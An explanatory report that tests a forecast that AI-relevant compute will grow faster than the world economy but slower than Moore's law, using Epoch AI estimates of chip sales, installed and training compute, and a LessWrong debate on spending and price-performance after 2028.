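# Will AI-relevant compute grow faster than the economy but slower than Moore's law?

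## The claim and its two reference rates

World economic output has grown by about 3% a year in recent decades. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, implies growth of roughly 41% a year, and forecasters have long used it as shorthand for the pace of computing in general. The two rates are natural bounds for guesses about how fast a technological civilisation will grow, and some forecasters expect growth over the next few decades to fall between them. This report asks whether the same will be true of AI-relevant compute, the computing power of chips suited to training and running AI models, because much of what people expect from AI depends on how quickly that supply grows.

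A short statement of the in-between view comes from a comment thread on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. On 3 July 2016, Alexey Turchin published "The map of future models" there, a classification of the ways people model the future. A reader objected that growth of 3% a year is exponential, not linear, though its rate is much lower than that of Moore's law (1.03^n rather than 2^n). The reply was that this was true, but that people who use the 3% model usually look only five or ten years ahead, when the growth still looks almost linear. The reader then forecast "exponential growth at some intermediate level for the next few decades" for civilisation as a whole, faster than 3% a year and slower than Moore's law, with a lot of uncertainty.

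The claim comes from a reader's forum comment. The reader gave no model and did not define what was supposed to grow, but did give a range. Ten years of the period it covers have passed, which is enough to start checking it.

### Exponential growth and the 3% trend

A quantity grows exponentially when it gains the same percentage every year. At a yearly growth rate g, something that starts at 1 reaches (1 + g)^t after t years. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives the doubling time:

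doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

At 3% annual growth, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.0296, or a little over 23 years. Conversely, a doubling time of T years implies an annual growth rate of 2^(1/T) − 1, so doubling every two years means growing 41.4% a year.

Both sides of the LessWrong exchange were right about the 3% model. Over ten years, compounding at 3% adds 34%, while adding a fixed 3% of the starting amount each year adds 30%, and few economic forecasts are accurate enough for that gap to matter. But over a century, the compounding economy grows to 19 times its starting size and the linear one to four times.

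*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) also supports the linear model. It finds that total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, has grown linearly across countries and periods. Under linear growth, the percentage rate falls over time. An economy that starts at 100 and adds 3 each year grows by 3% at first but by only 1.7% after 25 years. Output also depends on labour and capital, so the finding does not rule out steady 3% growth of the world economy, but it does make it unsafe to assume that growth won't fall below 3%.

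The 3% figure is roughly the sum of growth in output per person and growth in population. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, puts growth in output per person at about 2% a year since 1900 in countries at the technological frontier, with no sign of a speed-up. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* reports that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved to about 1%. The two rates add up to 3% partly by luck, because the frontier figure leaves out poorer countries, some of which have grown much faster while catching up. Growth in total economic activity has slowed less than population growth. The 3% reference rate describes recent decades, and no economic law keeps growth at that rate.

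### What Moore's law measures

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip makers Fairchild Semiconductor and Intel, wrote in 1965 that the number of components on an integrated circuit had been doubling every year, and he expected this to continue for at least another decade. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. Both forecasts were about components on a chip, not the speed of a whole computer, which also depends on whether the rest of the machine and its software can make use of a better chip.

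Moore's law was linked to cost early on. Chips gained components with little increase in price, so the cost of each component fell by about half with every doubling in their number. IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* describes how components became faster and cheaper as they shrank, which cut the cost of computers, digital cameras and much else. Computer buyers noticed price and speed and had no reason to count transistors, so "Moore's law" gradually came to mean cheaper computing.

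The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil took the idea furthest. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), an investor's blog post, reproduces an updated version of his chart of the computing power that $1,000 buys. The chart goes back more than a century, through vacuum-tube computers to electromechanical calculators. Those machines contained no chips, so the chart cannot show Moore's original observation, and the post calls it an abstraction of Moore's law. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so a constant growth rate would appear as a straight line. Kurzweil's line bends upwards, which means the growth rate has risen over time.

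The doubling time associated with Moore's law has changed, as has the law's meaning. The LessWrong reader compared 2^n with 1.03^n, with n presumably counting years in both, which makes Moore's law a doubling every year, or growth of 100%. Moore gave that figure in 1965 but revised it to a doubling every two years a decade later. Chips have since kept close to the revised rate. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion. That is 25 doublings in 51 years, almost exactly one every two years. A doubling every year would have put more than five billion billion transistors on the 2022 chip. LessWrong's reference page, *Technological Forecasting*, also gives two years. The reader was probably using 2^n loosely, to make a contrast, and the sensible reading of "slower than Moore's law" is slower than 41% a year,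 the growth rate that produces a doubling every two years.

A third common version of Moore's law is a doubling every 18 months. IEEE Spectrum describes this as the form on which the law eventually settled and converts it to 46% a year. That figure is a continuous rate (ln 2 / 1.5), so it isn't directly comparable with the 41% annual growth rate for a two-year doubling. An 18-month doubling compounds to 59% over a full year, while the continuous rate for a two-year doubling is 35%.

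The choice between an 18-month and a two-year doubling time for Moore's law changes published comparisons. AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, quotes an analysis in which the compute used in the largest AI training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.5 months. The analysis compared this with the 12-fold growth that Moore's law would have produced over the same period with an 18-month doubling time. With a two-year doubling time, the 12-fold figure drops to about six. That difference is trivial next to 300,000, but the gap between the two versions of Moore's law widens with every year of a forecast.

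The Moore's law reference rate is therefore fixed at a doubling every two years, or about 41% a year, whether or not chip makers keep up with it.

### How wide the range is

Small differences in a yearly rate turn into enormous ones over a few decades. Taking 25 years as the horizon:

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Multiple after 10 years | Multiple after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (recent world output) | 23.4 years | 1.3 | about 2 |
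| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 | 11 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 | 95 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 | 706 |
| 41% (Moore's law, two-year version) | 2 years | 32 | 5,800 |
| 59% (18-month version) | 1.5 years | 102 | 104,000 |
| 100% (one-year version) | 1 year | 1,024 | 34 million |

(The rows for 41% and 59% use the unrounded rates, 41.4% and 58.7%.)

After 25 years, the top of the intermediate range is about 2,800 times higher than the bottom. At the low end, world output would double in a generation, as it has been doing. At 10% a year, the world economy would grow as fast as China's did during its boom, and at 20% it would be nearly a hundred times larger after 25 years. "Somewhere in between" covers all of these outcomes, so the claim is easy to satisfy and not very informative without a narrower range. It would be even less informative if the reader had meant a doubling every year as the upper limit.

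The width also affects how to handle uncertainty about the rate. Suppose a forecaster thinks annual growth of 10% and 30% are equally likely. The average rate, 20%, gives a 95-fold increase over 25 years. But the average of the two outcomes is about 358-fold, nearly all of it from the 30% path. A single best-guess rate therefore understates the expected size of whatever is growing, and the understatement increases with the forecaster's uncertainty.

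### World output or AI compute

The LessWrong reader was talking about civilisation as a whole, and the obvious measure of that is world output. But Moore's law concerns a technology, so the comparison suggests a second version of the claim, that AI-relevant compute grows faster than the economy but slower than 41% a year. For decades computing power grew rapidly while the economy kept to roughly its usual pace, so a finding about one settles little about the other. Each version needs its own test, and there are data up to late 2026 for both.

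The two versions also require opposite changes. Growth in world output would have to speed up to enter the intermediate range, while growth in AI-relevant compute, which has lately been much faster than 41% a year, would have to slow down.

### The rival paths

The least dramatic alternative is a return to the 3% trend. This would change little for world output, but growth in compute would slow over a long period until the supply of AI chips grew no faster than the economy. Magnus Vinding argues for slow economic growth in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*. He points out that most economists do not expect an explosion, and adds that scientific progress has slowed, that Moore's law is coming to an end and that the growth of supercomputers has been slowing for years. However, he is arguing against growth many times faster than today's, and most of his points are compatible with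 a world economy growing at 6% or 8% a year.

The slow path is worth taking seriously even while a trend looks healthy, because an exponential curve looks the same as the early part of a logistic curve, according to LessWrong's reference page. A logistic curve is S-shaped and flattens out towards a ceiling, and its growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 1% of the ceiling, the quantity still grows at 99% of its original rate, and no realistic data set would reveal the difference. At half the ceiling, the rate has halved. A run of good years is therefore weak evidence about the next few decades, unless we have some independent idea of where the ceiling lies.

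The opposite possibility is growth at or above the Moore's law rate. Kurzweil's upward-bending line fits this possibility, as does *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, a statistical study that found shrinking doubling times in every trend it examined and fitted hyperbolic curves to the data. Unlike a quantity growing exponentially, one growing hyperbolically becomes infinite on a definite date. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into twice the length of the first.

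No physical quantity can do that, so the fit has to fail at some point. Coefficient Giving describes a famous case in which researchers fitted a curve to world population since the birth of Jesus and projected that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a day they chose as a joke. That date has now passed, and population growth had begun to slow by the end of the 1960s. A superexponential trend can therefore fit centuries of data well and still go wrong within a few years of its publication. This is a reason to distrust the extrapolation, but growth could still stay above 41% for a decade or two before the trend breaks.

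The remaining path is explosive growth, which Coefficient Giving defines as world output growing by more than 30% a year. At 30%, output would double in about two years and eight months. One argument Coefficient Giving sets out is that growth rates have risen a great deal over the past 10,000 years, and models that explain this rise by the accumulation of ideas imply that sufficiently advanced AI could make growth rates rise again.

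The intermediate range, from 3% to 41% a year, overlaps with explosive growth. An economy growing at 35% a year would fit both the LessWrong reader's claim and this definition of explosive growth. For world output, then, the claim differs from a forecast of explosive growth only between 3% and 30%. For AI-relevant compute, the upper limit stays at 41%.

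## Which compute is counted, and over what period

AI compute has at least six common measures, and their latest growth rates range from a little over 2 times a year to about 14 times. Nearly all of these rates come from one research institute, Epoch AI, which estimates how many AI chips exist and who uses them. The measures cover different years, and some track chips while others track electricity, the size of single training runs or improvements in software.

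### Chips sold and chips in existence

New compute is the computing power of the chips sold in a period, and installed compute is the computing power of all existing chips. Epoch AI measures both in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total peak speed in low-precision arithmetic, usually with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* counts the Siyuan 590, from the Chinese designer Cambricon, as 0.26 of an H100 because it performs 512 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about a quarter of the H100's rate.

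Most chip designers don't publish their sales volumes, so for several of them Epoch AI estimates volume by dividing revenue from AI chips by an estimated price. One check on this method comes from Nvidia, whose chief executive said the company had shipped the equivalent of 3 million Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gave 2.54 million, about 15% fewer. If the error stays at roughly the same percentage, it hardly affects a growth rate of 2 or 3 times a year.

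New compute has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, down from roughly 6 times in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 met the demand that followed ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is still slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. One sign against a slowdown is that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

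The usual figure for growth in installed compute, 3.3 times a year since 2022, is a second growth rate for new compute. Epoch AI fitted the trend to the H100-equivalents sold each quarter, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. But it presents the figure as growth in total capacity, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats it in that form. The rate exceeds 2.5 mainly because its period includes the surge of 2023.

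Installed compute has to be calculated by adding up sales. The quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's table sum to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2023 and 6.9 million by the end of 2024, a 4.4-fold rise. That growth figure is slightly too high because the table leaves out some smaller suppliers before 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total at about 20 million by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier, although the compute added that year was only 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. The total grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

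The total compute in use can grow at a faster rate than yearly sales. For example, suppose chip makers sell 1 unit of compute in year 0 and 6 units in year 1. Sales then multiply by 2.5 each year until year 5 and stay flat afterwards. Each chip is used for four years, including the year it is sold.

| Year | Sold | Growth in sales | Retired | Installed | Growth in installed compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
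| 0 | 1 | – | 0 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 6 | 6× | 0 | 7 | 7× |
| 2 | 15 | 2.5× | 0 | 22 | 3.1× |
| 3 | 37.5 | 2.5× | 0 | 59.5 | 2.7× |
| 4 | 93.8 | 2.5× | 1 | 152.3 | 2.6× |
| 5 | 234.4 | 2.5× | 6 | 380.6 | 2.5× |
| 6 | 234.4 | 1× | 15 | 600 | 1.6× |
| 7 | 234.4 | 1× | 37.5 | 796.9 | 1.3× |
| 8 | 234.4 | 1× | 93.8 | 937.5 | 1.2× |
| 9 | 234.4 | 1× | 234.4 | 937.5 | 1× |

In year 2, installed compute triples although sales grow only 2.5 times, because few chips existed before the surge. The gap between the two growth rates closes within about three years. The real totals have followed a similar path, growing 4.4 times, then 3, then 2.6.

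Retiring old chips barely changes installed compute while sales are growing fast. In year 4 of the example, it removes 1 unit out of 153. Epoch AI leaves retirement out of its totals for this reason, although it estimates that chips typically last only three to six years. Once sales level off, retirement determines the level at which installed compute stops growing. In the example, that level is four years' worth of sales, and installed compute reaches it three years after sales stop growing. A slowdown would therefore show up first in new compute.

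Not every chip sold is running. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take two. A constant delay lowers the amount of running compute but doesn't change its growth rate if that rate is steady.

### Leading laboratories and single training runs

The largest AI developers have increased their compute faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of them uses, whether owned or rented. OpenAI's compute grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase in two years, or about fourfold a year. No other leading laboratory has disclosed its capacity over time, so the growth rate for "leading laboratories"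 is based largely on OpenAI.

Epoch AI's central estimates for the other four at the end of 2025 are 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. Including OpenAI, the total is about 6.1 million, or just under 40% of the 16 million that were probably running. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because their parent companies also use chips for other purposes, such as recommending content and, in Google's case, renting out computing power.

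These laboratories' compute can grow faster than the world total only while their share of it can still rise. Epoch AI gives an example in which two companies hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, their growth has to slow to nearly the same rate as the total.

Training compute is the number of operations used to train one model, so it depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they are and how long they run. For frontier language models, it has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6, according to Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010 for notable models of all kinds. A laboratory whose chip capacity grows by a factor of 4 a year could increase its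 training compute by a factor of 5 a year if it also made its training runs 25% longer each year.

The largest training runs still use very little of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run when it compiled the figure, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, so 16 million of them could finish that run in under nine hours at peak speed, or in roughly a day at realistic efficiency. Training compute can keep growing faster than the supply of chips, but only for a limited time. If training compute grew fivefold a year and the supply 2.5-fold, then after eight or nine years the largest run would occupy every AI chip in the world for a full year.

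The growth rate for the largest single sites depends on the period measured. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3 times a year. For the leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, it found growth of 2.5 times a year. Growth is faster in the recent period, the opposite of the pattern for new compute.

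### Electricity and software

Power capacity is the electricity, in gigawatts, needed to run the chips and their data centres at full load. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's rated power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling, which gives about 30 gigawatts for all AI chips sold by the end of 2025. The same method gives about 13.5 gigawatts for those sold by the end of 2024, so capacity grew by a factor of about 2.2 in 2025.

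Power grows more slowly than compute because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts this gain at roughly 40% a year for leading chips. Multiplying the 2.2-fold growth in power by 1.4 gives about 3.1, close to the tripling of installed compute in the same year. The two estimates share the same sales data, so their agreement shows that they are consistent but isn't an independent check. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in each of 2024 and 2025, while its compute roughly quadrupled.

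Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, the performance a developer gets from each operation. If a better training method reaches the same results with half the operations, effective compute doubles without any new chips. The evidence on its growth rate is weaker than for the other measures. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, a secondary source, credits Epoch AI with an estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8 months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), or grows about 2.8-fold a year. Multiplied by the 5-fold annual growth in training compute, this means effective training compute grows about 14-fold a year, with a range of 9-fold to 26-fold from the uncertainty in efficiency alone.

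A rate measured for one use of AI may not hold for others. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level chosen. Cheaper chips account for part of that fall, but the spread suggests that gains from software vary greatly between tasks.

AI-relevant compute counts only chips, so its growth could drop into the intermediate range while effective compute kept growing very fast. If hardware grew by 10% a year and algorithmic efficiency still grew by a factor of 2.8 a year, effective compute would triple every year. Anyone who expects effective compute to grow more slowly than Moore's law is therefore also predicting a slowdown in software.

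### One set of chips, two growth rates

Even when the same chips are counted, the growth rate depends on the work they do. According to Epoch AI, the total capacity of AI chips grew 2.6 times in 8-bit operations between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, but 4.6 times for agentic inference. Agentic inference means running a trained model on long tasks that take many steps.

The second figure comes from Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the calculation in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* ("Total AI chip capacity grew 4.6 times in a year"). Each request comes with 262,000 tokens (pieces of text) that the system has already processed and stored, and adds about 1,000 new ones. The chip has to keep reading from that store to answer, so its capacity depends on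 its memory and its connections to other chips as well as its arithmetic. On this index, Nvidia's GB300 has 8 times the capacity of the older H200, a much bigger advantage than it has in 8-bit operations.

By mid-2026, Blackwell chips, including the GB300, made up 50% of the total in 8-bit operations but about 73% on the inference index. They therefore offered about 2.7 times as much agentic inference per 8-bit operation as the other chips. As they spread, the average chip became better suited to agentic inference, which accounts for the gap between 2.6 and 4.6.

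The estimated growth rate of 4.6 has a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1, which accounts for uncertainty about shipments and the mix of chips but not about how well the index predicts real performance. In a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half its calculated throughput. The growth rate is unaffected if older chips fall short by the same proportion, but 4.6 is too high if software makes better use of older chips than of the GB300.

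The index will probably grow more slowly from now on. iXBT reports that the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 had 3.3 times the agentic capacity of those sold a year earlier, so the additions are growing more slowly than the total, as in year 2 of the example above. Nvidia's VR200 should have about 2.2 times the capacity per chip of the GB300, which had 8 times that of the H200.

Both growth rates are correct for what they measure. The 8-bit figure is better for testing the claim, because the sales estimates in H100-equivalents go back to 2022 and do not depend on one kind of task. But the 8-bit figure leaves out improvements in memory, so it can understate growth in what the chips can do.

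### Average growth and growth in a single year

| Measure | Growth per year | As a percentage | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power capacity | 2.2× | 120% | 10.5 months | 2025 |
| New compute | 2.5× | 150% | 9 months | since 2024 |
| Installed compute | 2.6× | 160% | 8.7 months | mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
| Compute used by OpenAI | about 4× | about 300% | 6 months | 2024 and 2025 |
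| Agentic inference capacity | 4.6× | 360% | 5.5 months | mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
| Training compute | 5× | 400% | 5.2 months | since 2020 |
| Effective training compute | about 14× | about 1,300% | about 3 months | periods differ |
| Moore's law rate | 1.41× | 41% | 24 months | reference |

Every measure of AI-relevant compute has been growing at several times the Moore's law rate, so a forecast of growth between 3% and 41% a year can only be correct for later years or for an average over a long period.

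New compute can grow faster than the Moore's law rate for several years and still average less than that rate over 25 years. Growth at the Moore's law rate would multiply compute by 5,800 over the full period. If new compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year for the next four years, it multiplies by 39. To stay below the limit, it can then multiply by no more than 5,800 / 39, or about 148, over the remaining 21 years. The 21st root of 148 is 1.27, so later growth has to average less than about 27% a year. If growth fell immediately to 3% a year after the first four years, the 25-year average would still be almost 19% a year.

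The same calculation for other lengths of boom gives:

| Further years at 2.5× | Later growth must average less than | 25-year average if growth falls straight to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 3% |
| 2 | 35% | 11% |
| 4 | 27% | 19% |
| 6 | 18% | 27% |
| 8 | 8% | 37% |
| 9 | 2.6% | 42% |

Nine more years at the present rate would push the average above 41%, even if growth then dropped to 3%. If the boom instead lasted two to eight years before growth dropped to 3%, the average would fall within the range, but growth in any single year would not be close to that average. An accurate forecast of the average could therefore be a poor guide to growth in a particular year.

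The starting date also matters. If the 25 years began in January 2023, they would include the year of 6-fold growth and three years of 2.5-fold growth, for a total of about 94-fold by the end of 2026. Growth over the next 21 years, including any further boom years, would then have to average less than 22% a year.

The choice between new and installed compute matters less over so long a period, but it still makes a difference. If sales grow 2.5 times a year for four more years and then 3% a year, and chips last four years as before, installed compute grows by an average of about 23% a year, against 19% for new compute. Installed compute grows faster because it rises from only about 1.6 times the latest year's sales during the fast growth, when earlier years' sales were much smaller, to 3.8 times at 3% growth.

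The claim therefore has to specify both a measure and a period. One testable version is that new compute, measured in H100-equivalents, will grow by an average of 3% to 41% a year over the 25 years from the end of 2026. That forecast could still be right if new compute kept growing at today's pace for several more years. But a forecast of less than 41% growth in every one of those 25 years would be wrong if new compute doubled in 2027.

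## Splitting compute growth into spending and price-performance

The amount of new compute in a year depends on how much buyers spend on AI hardware and how much computing power each dollar buys. The second quantity is price-performance, measured in operations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar. Multiplying the two gives the compute bought:

new compute = spending × price-performance

New compute equals spending times price-performance by definition, so if spending grows by a factor of s in a year and price-performance by a factor of p, new compute grows by a factor of s × p. New compute has lately grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If price-performance improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, a common estimate, then spending must be growing by a factor of 2.5 / 1.4, or about 1.8. Nearly two-thirds of the recent doublings in new compute therefore came from higher spending, and the rest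 from better or cheaper hardware.

### What the intermediate range requires

Suppose the investment boom ends, spending on AI hardware settles at a fixed share of an economy growing by 3% a year, and price-performance improves at the Moore's law rate. New compute then grows by about 46% a year (1.03 × 1.414 = 1.457). It doubles every 22 months and multiplies by about 12,000 in 25 years, about twice as much as at the Moore's law rate.

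This example is a problem for the forecast that compute will grow more slowly than Moore's law, because compute grows faster than that with only unremarkable growth in spending. To keep compute growth below 41%, either price-performance has to improve more slowly than the Moore's law rate or spending has to stop growing. The table shows how the two trade off.

| Growth in price-performance per year | Spending growth must stay below |
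|---|---|
| 10% | 29% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 30% | 9% |
| 37% | 3% |
| 40% | 1% |
| 41.4% | 0% |
| 50% | −6% (spending has to shrink) |

Compute growth is much further from the bottom of the range. If price-performance improves by 40% a year, spending would have to fall by more than 26% a year for compute to grow more slowly than the economy.

These limits apply to growth in a single year. The 25-year average also includes the boom years, so price-performance has to slow down more. If new compute grows 2.5-fold a year for two more years and spending then grows by 3% a year, price-performance can improve by no more than about 31% a year after the boom. With four more boom years the limit is about 23%, and with six it is about 15%.

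### Nesov's argument for a slowdown

Vladimir Nesov's LessWrong post *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) applies the same split to training systems, the sets of chips that developers use to train their largest models. Its figures for 2022 and 2024 are estimates of existing systems. The 2026 figures describe a data centre then under construction for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, and the later ones are extrapolations.

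| Year | Training system | Operations per second (16-bit) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 Nvidia A100s (GPT-4) | 7.2 × 10^18 | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s (Grok 3, GPT-4.5) | 10^20 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips (Abilene) | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | on trend | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion |
| 2030 | on trend | – | $770 billion |

Between 2022 and 2026, the computing power of the largest system rises about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year. Nesov split the growth between 2024 and 2026 into spending and price-performance. The cost of a system rises 2.35-fold a year. A 2024 system costs about $45,000 per H100, while a Blackwell chip with 2.5 times the performance costs about $55,000, including its share of the rest of the data centre. Price-performance therefore grows 1.42-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.39 for the long-run trend.

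Multiplying 2.35 by 1.42 gives 3.3, a little below 3.55. The gap exists because compute grew faster between 2022 and 2024 than it was expected to grow over the next two years.

Nesov considered a $140 billion system in 2028 borderline plausible, but thought nobody would pay $770 billion for one in 2030 unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. If it hasn't, spending on the largest system stops rising, and compute grows only as fast as price-performance, by a factor of 1.4 a year.

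At 3.55-fold annual growth, training systems become about 2,000 times more powerful between 2022 and 2028. At 1.4-fold annual growth, the next 2,000-fold rise takes 22.6 years (ln 2,000 / ln 1.4), until about 2050. Nesov described the later pace as 3.7 times slower, based on the time needed to reach the same multiple. The doubling time lengthens from under seven months to just over two years.

A doubling time of just over two years is within about one percentage point a year of the Moore's law rate. What Nesov called a slowdown would therefore bring compute growth only to the top of the intermediate range, and it assumes that spending doesn't rise. If spending rose by slightly more than 1% a year after inflation, growth would be above the range again.

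The result is also sensitive to the estimate of price-performance. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* gives a shorter version of the argument in two-year steps, with cost rising 6-fold, compute 14-fold and price-performance 2.2-fold. A 2.2-fold gain every two years is 48% a year, so compute would outgrow Moore's law even with flat spending. When a commenter questioned the figure, Nesov agreed that it was above the usual 1.4-fold a year.

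Over 25 years, Nesov's path is well above the range. If training systems grow 3.55-fold a year from 2026 to 2028 and 1.4-fold a year for the next 23 years, they grow about 51% a year on average. That is ten points above the Moore's law rate, because the first two years raise the average and growth in the other 23 is barely below that rate.

### Counting chip area instead of dollars

A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* worried that dollar figures mix technical progress with changes in prices and profits, and proposed a second identity based on the physical supply of chips:

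training compute = performance per unit of chip area × chip area produced × share of chips used in the run × training time

The commenter expected that, in the three years after mid-2025, performance per square millimetre would grow by a factor of 1.35 a year, production of AI chips by 1.65 and the share used in the largest run by 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of about 3.4 a year, close to Nesov's 3.55.

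Two of these factors include gains that cannot continue. AI chips took up only 5–10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, so output could rise quickly using existing capacity. Once AI has taken up that capacity, production can grow only as fast as companies build factories. The share used in one run cannot keep rising either, so its growth factor must eventually fall to 1. The commenter's central long-run guesses were 1.3 for production and 1.2 for performance per area, which multiply to 1.56 a year.

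The total supply of AI chips depends only on the first two factors, since giving one training run a bigger share doesn't add chips. The near-term guesses for those factors give 1.35 × 1.65, or 2.2-fold growth a year, somewhat below the recent 2.5-fold. The long-run figure is still 1.56, or growth of 56% a year, which is well above the range. The commenter's forecast therefore applies to new compute as well as to training systems.

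Nesov objected that the share of the world's chips in one company's training system is a ratio of two nearly unrelated numbers. Nesov argued that a company's budget determines the size of its system, and that chip supply matters more for the worldwide build-out of computing power to run models. The last point is a reason to take the commenter's method seriously for AI-relevant compute as a whole.

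### Whether falling margins explain the gap

The gap between annual growth factors of 1.4 and 1.56 compounds to more than elevenfold over 22.6 years. The commenter suspected that Nesov had assumed constant profit margins for chip designers. Nvidia charges far more for its chips than they cost to make. If investment stopped growing, competition might force prices down, and the same budget would then buy more compute.

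Nesov calculated how much this could add. A 2024 system cost about $49,000 per H100:

- $33,800 for the server
- about $10,200 for networking
- about $5,000 for land, buildings, power and cooling

Even if 90% of the server price were profit that buyers could avoid paying, the total would fall by only about 62%. Nesov took 60% as roughly the most that buyers could save. Saving that much would let each dollar buy about two and a half times as much compute. Price-performance improves by that much in about 2.8 years if it grows 1.4-fold a year. The one-time gain from lower margins would therefore shorten the 22.6-year wait to about 20 years.

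A one-time gain of this size could explain the gap between 1.4 and 1.56 for eight or nine years, but not for two decades. The commenter accepted that margins were not the whole explanation.

One commenter expected the gain to be fourfold, which would require avoidable profits to make up 75% of a data centre's cost. Another replied that, based on newer figures, Nvidia's margin was only about 25% of that cost. That would make the gain about 1.3-fold, or less than a year of normal progress. Buyers with cheaper chips of their own, such as Google, already have some of this gain.

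The timing of a price cut also affects how much compute growth slows after the boom. Nesov expected companies with cheaper chips to buy more of them for the same money. If margins fall before 2029, that extra compute arrives during the boom. Growth after 2030 would then start from a higher level but be no faster, so the drop in the growth rate between the two periods would be larger.

### How the two estimates came together

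Nesov then reconsidered the assumption of flat spending. The largest projects of the dot-com boom around 2000 cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could afford about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. By analogy, Nesov supposed that the largest AI companies of 2050 would spend three times $140 billion a year and put two years' spending into one training system. Such a system would cost $840 billion, six times as much as the 2028 one.

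This brings the second 2,000-fold rise forward by about five years, to 2045. Between 2028 and 2045, spending then grows by a factor of 1.1 a year and price-performance by 1.4, so compute grows by a factor of about 1.55 a year. Nesov and the commenter, who had estimated 1.56, agreed that about 1.55 was roughly plausible. Nesov expected a crash in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower base.

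The agreement is weaker evidence than two separate forecasts would be, since Nesov arrived at the higher figure during the argument and the inputs were round guesses. But even in a scenario where AI disappoints commercially, both participants concluded that compute would grow faster than Moore's law, because they assumed that hardware would keep improving quickly after the boom.

Another commenter challenged that assumption. Better chips require research, and chip sales pay for much of it. If spending on AI chips stops growing, research budgets may too, and price-performance may then improve more slowly. The identity would still hold, but its two factors would slow together. With flat spending and price-performance improving by only 20% a year, compute would grow by 20% a year, near the middle of the range.

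Nesov replied that 1.4 was an anchor taken from a decades-long trend, and did not claim to know what would sustain that trend. Nesov added that a stall in price-performance would make the slowdown more severe, though growing use of AI would probably keep spending from going completely flat. The forecast that compute will grow more slowly than Moore's law depends heavily on whether the commenter's concern is correct.

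### The systems built by 2026

Nesov's forecast for Abilene can now be compared with Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), which puts the finished site at 1.02 million H100-equivalents and $31.2 billion on 1 November 2026. Six of its eight buildings were in use by 10 September, when Oracle, which owns the chips, announced that it had delivered them to OpenAI. Epoch AI inferred the date for the last two from satellite images and the pace of earlier construction.

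At 10^15 operations a second per H100, Nesov's 1.1 × 10^21 corresponds to 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

| | Nesov's forecast for 2026 | Estimate for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (H100-equivalents) | 1.1 million | 1.02 million |
| Cost | $22–28 billion | $31.2 billion |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | about $22,000 | about $31,000 |
| Yearly growth in compute since 2024 | 3.3× | 3.2× |
| Yearly growth in cost since 2024 | 2.35× | 2.6× |
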